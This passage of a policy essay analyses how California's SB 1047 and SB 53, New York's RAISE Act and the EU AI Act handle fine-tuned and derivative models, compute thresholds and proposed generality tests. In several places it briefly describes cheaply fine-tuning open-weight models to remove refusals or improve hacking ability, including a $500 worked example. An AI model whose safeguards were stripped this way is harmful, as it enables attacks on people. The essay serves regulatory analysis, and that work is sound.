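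The same words appear in AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), so they are not a misprint in one version. The law firm Foley & Lardner nevertheless read the bill as covering all fine-tunes below 3 × 10^25 operations, which was probably the intention. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version had no cost figure in its fine-tuning threshold. The drafters seem to have added the $10 million later and attached it to both definitions. A court would have had good reason to correct the result, since it makes little sense to hold a developer responsible for a stranger's $20 million modification but not for a $20 one.

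### Should developers answer for what others build?

SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. This was one of the most disputed parts of the bill.

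Opponents, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in August 2024, argued that developers cannot predict or control what others do with a model. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the finished product. Many people who worked with open-weight models also feared that companies would stop releasing them.

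SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, but not to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*, the attorney general could fine a developer for a lack of reasonable care only if the violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise, a court could only order the developer to comply. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. Developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, so a company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies held by others.

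Supporters also argued that the original developer usually has the money and expertise to test a model before release, while the hobbyist who modifies it usually has neither. Wallace and colleagues' attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous show that a company can try out an attacker's fine-tuning in advance. The claim that nobody could have predicted a modification is weak when the modification is cheap and familiar, such as removing refusals.

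The opponents' argument is stronger for expensive modifications. At the prices above, someone could have spent $60 million training a model in biology, and the original developer would still have had a duty of care over the result. A court might well have decided that no reasonable developer could have tested for this, but the developer could not have known how the court would rule before releasing the model.

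Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 (Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* attributes its failure to concerns about innovation). In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This criticism applies to size thresholds in general, including those in the law he signed a year later.

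### Adaptable, but only above the floor

SB 53, which replaced SB 1047's approach, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Because a model must meet every condition, the adaptability wording can only exclude models. A definition based on size alone, like SB 1047's, would cover more. The manual translator may well be adaptable, but it fails two other conditions, because its developer designed it for translation rather than generality and its 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP is less than 1/800 of the threshold. With 2 billion parameters, it would need about 8,300 trillion tokens of training to exceed the threshold. A very large specialist model would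 still fail the design condition, even if it could learn a hundred new tasks with little training.

The wider category of foundation models does matter in a few places without the compute floor:

- When developers assess catastrophic risk, they can disregard information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". They can't disregard a risk merely because a small open-weight chatbot already gives the same information. SB 1047 would have let them, and NTIA's marginal-risk test also compared new models with existing ones.
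- The whistleblower rules protect certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks from any foundation model, whatever its size.
- The state encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving smaller foundation models, but does not require it.

SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training toward its threshold, along with any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, which most naturally means the person's own compute. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more, the result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model. Yet neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so neither has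 the duties of one. The EU's rules have a similar gap just below 10^25 FLOP.

SB 53 has no category for derivative models. But it defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that deploying the model will materially contribute to a disaster. A developer that publishes weights should therefore consider foreseeable fine-tuning when it assesses risk. However, the law mainly requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow their own plans for managing such risks. It does not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model, and only they face its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

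### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act; New York State Senate, 2025) in June 2025. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to test whether someone could modify it in a way that increased the risk.

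It also had a more precise rule on harm caused by other people. The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This largely meets the objection about unpredictable uses, but it might also have excused too much. If a million people download a model and one of them fine-tunes it for an attack, the attack may be foreseeable without being a probable consequence of the release.

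The signed version was the only one of the four texts to cover distillation explicitly. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* notes that companies use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own flagship models, and that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using it on ChatGPT. The clause would have worked better for companies distilling their own models than for those copying a rival's. It covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A company that had spent only $6 million on training, all of it to copy a rival's chatbot, would have had no duties.

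Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

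The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the original article and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It drops the distillation clause, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the rule on harm by other people. Developers can still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. New York is stricter than California in some other respects. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents, while California gives them 15 days.

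### A $500 modification

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue publishes the weights of a chatbot that has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

At the prices used above, the training cost about $250 million, so the model passes every size threshold. A hobbyist then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of hacking exercises, which removes its refusals and makes it better at breaking into computers:

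6 × (4 × 10^11) × (10^8) = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

This takes 167 processor-hours and costs $500.

The hobbyist used 1/125,000 of the compute needed to become a developer under SB 1047. The company would have had to consider such modifications in its tests and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from the derivative. On the literal reading, however, the $500 copy would have counted as a derivative only if the hobbyist had combined it with other software. Even if it was not a derivative, the company would still have had to test for the effects of later modifications.

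The RAISE Act as signed would also have imposed no duties on the hobbyist. If the hobbyist used the model to cause a critical harm, the company's responsibility would have depended on whether the attack was a probable consequence of the release and whether better safeguards could have prevented it.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not treat the hobbyist as a frontier developer either, because the fine-tuning used less than 1/400,000 of the required compute. The company must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and summaries of its assessments, which should cover foreseeable modifications like this one. If it follows its published plan and reports honestly, it can probably comply with both laws even though the dangerous copy exists.

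The original training of the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/140 of the floor. Fine-tuning it on the same data would cost $10. Neither the original developer nor the hobbyist would have any duties under any of the four texts, however dangerous the fine-tuned model was.

### Which rules apply in December 2026?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

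California's definitions may soon change. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "foundation model", the term whose definition mentions adaptability. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. A definition based on what a model could learn through inexpensive fine-tuning would meet all three criteria poorly.

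The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws but does not appear to have succeeded with these two. President Trump issued an executive order against such laws in December 2025 (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and six months later states were increasingly passing AI laws (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). In late November 2026 the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

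Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed restricting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws and allowed the federal government to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

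The sponsors of the House draft later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, says the bill would cover developers that invest heavily in AI research and development. Coverage would then depend mainly on a company's spending, so someone who spent $10 making a small model dangerous would still not be covered.

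## Could a legal test measure what a model can cheaply learn?

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can check them against their own records, but compute poorly predicts what someone could teach a model for $10. Several researchers have proposed measuring abilities or risks more directly. Two of the proposals come from a pool of 15 outside experts run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, from September 2024 to June 2025. Their work informed the Commission's guidelines but does not represent the Commission's position.

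### Scoring a model's generality

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, avoid having to count tasks by measuring the abilities that tasks require. They began with a list of 14 abilities, partly based on research into human intelligence, and kept four that they consider the minimum for a general-purpose model:

- **Attention and search:** finding the relevant items in a stream of information.
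- **Comprehension and expression:** understanding language or other meaningful content, and producing it.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples, instructions or demonstrations.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** working with numbers and drawing conclusions from rules.

They left out abilities such as navigation and controlling a body, and accept that someone else might reasonably choose a different four.

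They measure the abilities with ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a test question demands. A puzzle about train timetables, for example, might demand little searching but a lot of reasoning. The test set contains more than 16,000 rated questions, and human reviewers have checked the ratings.

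Testers then give the questions to the model they want to classify. To measure its reasoning at level 3, they use the questions that require level 3 reasoning, except those that require another ability above level 3, so that a wrong answer probably reflects poor reasoning. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. If it answers 60 per cent correctly at level 3 and 40 per cent at level 4, its score is about 3.5.

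Burden and colleagues want each level to correspond to a share of the human population, so that one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Researchers could check the lower levels with paid volunteers. At level 5 they would need about 100,000 people to expect one correct answer, so they would have to extrapolate.

Finally, testers combine the scores into one measure of generality. They can take an average, or require the model to reach a pass mark in enough of the domains, such as three out of four. An ordinary average lets a strong domain make up for a weak one, while a harmonic mean penalises weak domains more. The choice made little difference for the 15 language models in the study, because most were about equally good in every domain. These are the ordinary averages for ten of them:

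| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 3.68 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 2.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |

The pass mark matters far more. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to the authorities, but suggest that 4.0 fits the law's idea of competence well. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that 4.0 would capture, but by their figures it narrowly fails. Llama 3.1 405B, which Hacker and Holweg treat as a model with systemic risk, also fails, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes. A mark of 4.0 therefore looks too high for a definition meant to cover ordinary general-purpose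 models as well as the most advanced ones.

### Tested as released

The framework measures the abilities a model displays, and its procedure has no fine-tuning step. Abilities displayed with the help of prompts, worked examples within a prompt or tools such as web search can count if the authority specifies these aids in advance. One of the four domains covers learning, but the model has to learn during the test, without any change to its parameters.

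DeepSeek made its models in the table by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own, much larger R1 model. Burden and colleagues score the finished versions but not the Qwen models that DeepSeek started from, so the scores do not measure how much ability the fine-tuning added.

The procedure also excludes, before any scoring, models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This step would probably exclude both the manual translator, which translates whatever a user types, and the genome model. The framework is clearly better than counting compute for deciding what a model can do today, but, like the Commission's own examples, it doesn't account for what a specialist model could learn with a little fine-tuning.

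### Comparing a model before and after

The companion study asks when a modified general-purpose model has changed enough to count as a new one. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest scoring the original and the modified model in the same four domains and adding up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

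d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

where a₁ to a₄ are the original model's scores and b₁ to b₄ the modified model's. If fine-tuning raises reasoning from 3.0 to 4.0, lowers comprehension from 3.0 to 2.5 and changes nothing else, d is 1.5.

Successive changes in the same direction add up under this measure. If one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.5 more, the final model is 1.0 away from the original. That would help with chains of modifications, which the EU's one-third rule does not address. But by this measure, a company that badly damaged a model would have changed it as much as one that greatly improved it.

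Testers could instead compare the two models' answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would show by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the questions have four possible answers, the original model gets 70 per cent right and the modified one gets 80 per cent right. By chance, both would be right on 56 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 2 per cent, for a total agreement of 58 per cent. If they actually agree on 75 per cent of questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.40. Two models that gave identical answers would score 1. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every answer.

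Two models with the same ability scores can get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare ability scores, because the AI Act's definition concerns a wide range of tasks and a comparison of individual answers depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. They acknowledge that comparing ability scores would not detect a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks. This is a serious gap, because a modification that improves only hacking or biology skills may be the kind that worries a regulator.

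Removing a model's refusals might not change its abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also measuring propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but leave this for future work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since addressed how to measure them.

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so the study also considers proxies: the money or compute spent on a modification, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. To test a proxy, researchers would apply one method, such as training adapters, in different amounts to several models and check whether the proxy predicted the change in ability scores. They would set a threshold only after this test.

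Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it, so their study provides no evidence that a third of the original compute, or any other figure, marks a significant change. They also warn that some methods achieve more than others with the same compute, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

They considered whether a provider could calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model. They knew of no technique for doing this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. For now, a provider can only find out what fine-tuning would do by trying it.

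### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule, under which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Their "compute and consequence scanning" test would also make someone a provider if a technically informed review found that their modification creates major risks. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to notice.

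They reject the assumption that a small modification must be a harmless one, because fine-tuning on a few bad examples can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They also think that requiring full tests after every modification would overburden small companies. Their test gives results like these:

| Modification | More than a third of the compute? | Major new risk? | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
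| Letting a model search an ordinary company archive | No training involved | No | No |
| Letting it search a nuclear safety agency's files | No training involved | Possibly | If the review finds a major risk |
| Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| Fine-tuning on hate speech | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling refusals by changing the parameters | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

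The test would cover the hobbyist who spent $500 making a chatbot better at hacking, but not the buyer who taught the manual translator about washing machines. A modification that created systemic risk would trigger the heavier duties for models with systemic risk, and one that created other relevant risks would trigger only the ordinary duties. Hacker and Holweg would also like the law to add intermediate duties, so that minor modifications would require only an internal review and some documentation.

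The review's weakness is that a company can list only the risks it thinks of, while Hacker and Holweg worry about side effects that nobody expects. They recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models, which would reveal some of these effects but also bring back much of the cost they hoped to avoid. "Major risk" is also vague, so two careful companies might reach different conclusions about the same modification.

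Their test applies only to modified models. For unmodified models, they would interpret generality more broadly than the AI Office did in its April 2025 draft. They would count a model that only writes code as general-purpose, because its code might run in hospitals, banks or weapons, and one developer can prevent problems more cheaply than a thousand customers can. They would exempt only tools with a very narrow function, such as completing lines of code in one programming language for one field. This approach takes more account of how people use a model's existing abilities, but not of what the model could learn.

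### A test by budget

A test could directly measure what a model can learn within a fixed budget. Suppose an authority published a list of tasks, a pass mark for each and a budget, B. A model would be general-purpose if testers could fine-tune a single copy of it, for no more than B, to pass a wide range of the tasks. BERT would probably fail because it needs a separate copy for each task. The manual translator might pass if an hour of training on varied examples brought back enough of its old skills. A company could then no longer avoid the rules by narrowing a general model just before release.

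Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this idea in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can bring it to performance δ. The program contains whatever someone adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or an adapter. Before adaptation, the three models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much storage as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent.

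A budget set in money would suit a law better than the measure used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A very short program could be expensive to find. Their measure also counts prompts, which bring out only displayed abilities.

### Two budgets for a maths model

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters that Alibaba trained mainly on mathematics. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it into VibeThinker-1.5B, which can also write programs and answer science questions. The table compares VibeThinker-1.5B with two other models that anyone can download. The coding test is LiveCodeBench v6 and the science test is GPQA Diamond.

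| Model | Cost of the further training | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as released | None | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | $4,500 | 16.3% | 20.5% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | $7,800 | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, as released | None | 54.9% | 66.0% |

Suppose the pass mark is 50 per cent on both tests. With a budget of $10,000, the maths model can reach it in coding but narrowly falls short in science. The table doesn't show that the model can reach it in either subject with $5,000. DeepScaleR is the closest comparison, but its developers were training for mathematics, so someone who trained for coding might do better. They also started from a version of the model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned, and the $4,500 doesn't include the cost of that earlier work.

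The maths model would probably not be general-purpose even with the larger budget, because coding and mathematics do not make up a wide range of tasks. Lowering the pass mark to 45 per cent would add science, so the result depends heavily on details such as the pass mark. The original model's science score is also below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. The model may often have failed to answer in the required form, in which case a better prompt might have achieved part of the improvement without training.

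The authority would also have to decide what counts towards the budget. Most of the training data was public, and the $7,800 covers only about 3,900 hours of processor time at $2 an hour, not salaries. If it included one engineer's pay for a few months, the ability would cost more than either budget allows. At a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the training used at most 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than half the lowest threshold that the Commission applies to a modifier who doesn't know the original compute.

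Anyone who only wants a model that can write programs could download gpt-oss-20b and spend nothing on training. Releasing the maths model therefore did not make this ability cheaper to obtain, at least once gpt-oss-20b was available. The comparison is rough, because some of the models may have taken an easier version of the coding test. It also ignores running costs. VibeThinker-1.5B is small enough to run on a phone, and the closest free alternative of that size in Xu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-1.7B, scored only 26.9 per cent on coding. For someone who needed a model that small, the $7,800 paid for better coding ability than the free alternatives in that comparison offered.

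Whether the law should make this comparison depends on the rule's purpose. It makes sense for rules about danger, where it resembles the marginal-risk test in American policy. It makes less sense for the AI Act's duty to document a model, because a company building on the maths model needs to know about that model, however many others are available.

### With enough money, every model is general

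A modest budget would keep the test from treating every model as general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to the pretrained Olmo 3 7B and to an untrained copy with random parameters. On the school maths problems, the pretrained model reached 67.6 per cent, while the untrained copy never got above 1.1 per cent.

A model's size may also limit what fine-tuning can achieve. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to VibeThinker-1.5B, suggests that developers can train a small model to reason well, but that broad knowledge needs many parameters. The new 3-billion-parameter model matches some far larger ones in mathematics but trails them on science questions. If this is right, fine-tuning could not give a very small specialist model broad knowledge.

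The authority would still have to choose a budget. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to pick a single combination of budget and performance, so they studied the whole range. A law needs one figure. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's indicative criterion.

### The cheapest method is unknown

Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so experiments give only an upper limit on that length. A budget in money has the same problem, because a cheaper method may always exist.

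How much a model gains from fine-tuning can depend heavily on the method. The original maths model scored 6.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Xu and colleagues report that their method raised its score to 80.3 per cent, while another research group's method, which had attracted a lot of attention, raised it to only 6.87. Methods also improve quickly. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 51.1 per cent on the coding test, and VibeThinker-3B, which appeared seven months later, scored 80.2. Part of that gain came from doubling the size and starting from a model trained for coding.

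An authority could deal with this by publishing a standard set of fine-tuning methods and datasets and updating it every year or two. Each model would be tested with the methods listed at its release, so later discoveries would not change its status. The results would be predictable, but they would underestimate what a skilled outsider could train the model to do. That seems acceptable for deciding who must keep records, but much less acceptable for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

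### The cost of testing

If the list had 20 tasks and testers spent $10,000 on each, the test would cost $200,000. Training the manual translator cost about $250,000 at the processor prices used earlier, so the test would nearly double the developer's computing costs.

Testers could save most of this by fine-tuning one copy on a mixture of examples from all 20 tasks, which would also match the AI Act's focus on a single model. They could then score the copy with the ADeLe questions if they skipped the step that excludes models that cannot take instructions at release. The Commission could use its compute criterion as a filter and test only models above 10^23 FLOP whose developers claim they are specialists. This filter would still miss small models distilled from powerful ones.

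### Knowing in advance

Companies need to know which rules apply before they spend money on training a model, but they cannot fine-tune the finished model until after training. A developer could test an earlier model of the same kind, or a partly trained version, but the finished model might need less fine-tuning to gain the same abilities.

The law could reduce the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the authority. A developer whose model performed only a narrow set of tasks would have no duties unless the authority showed that the model could learn many more with the published methods and budget. The duties would then begin at a later date, without penalties for the time before. Companies could plan under such a rule, although thousands of people might have downloaded an open-weight model before its developer received the decision.

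This objection is weaker when a provider is assessing the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. The provider knows the duties apply and has to keep its assessment up to date anyway. With a published budget, it would also know how much fine-tuning to try. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the provider currently decides that based on its own judgement of who might misuse the model.
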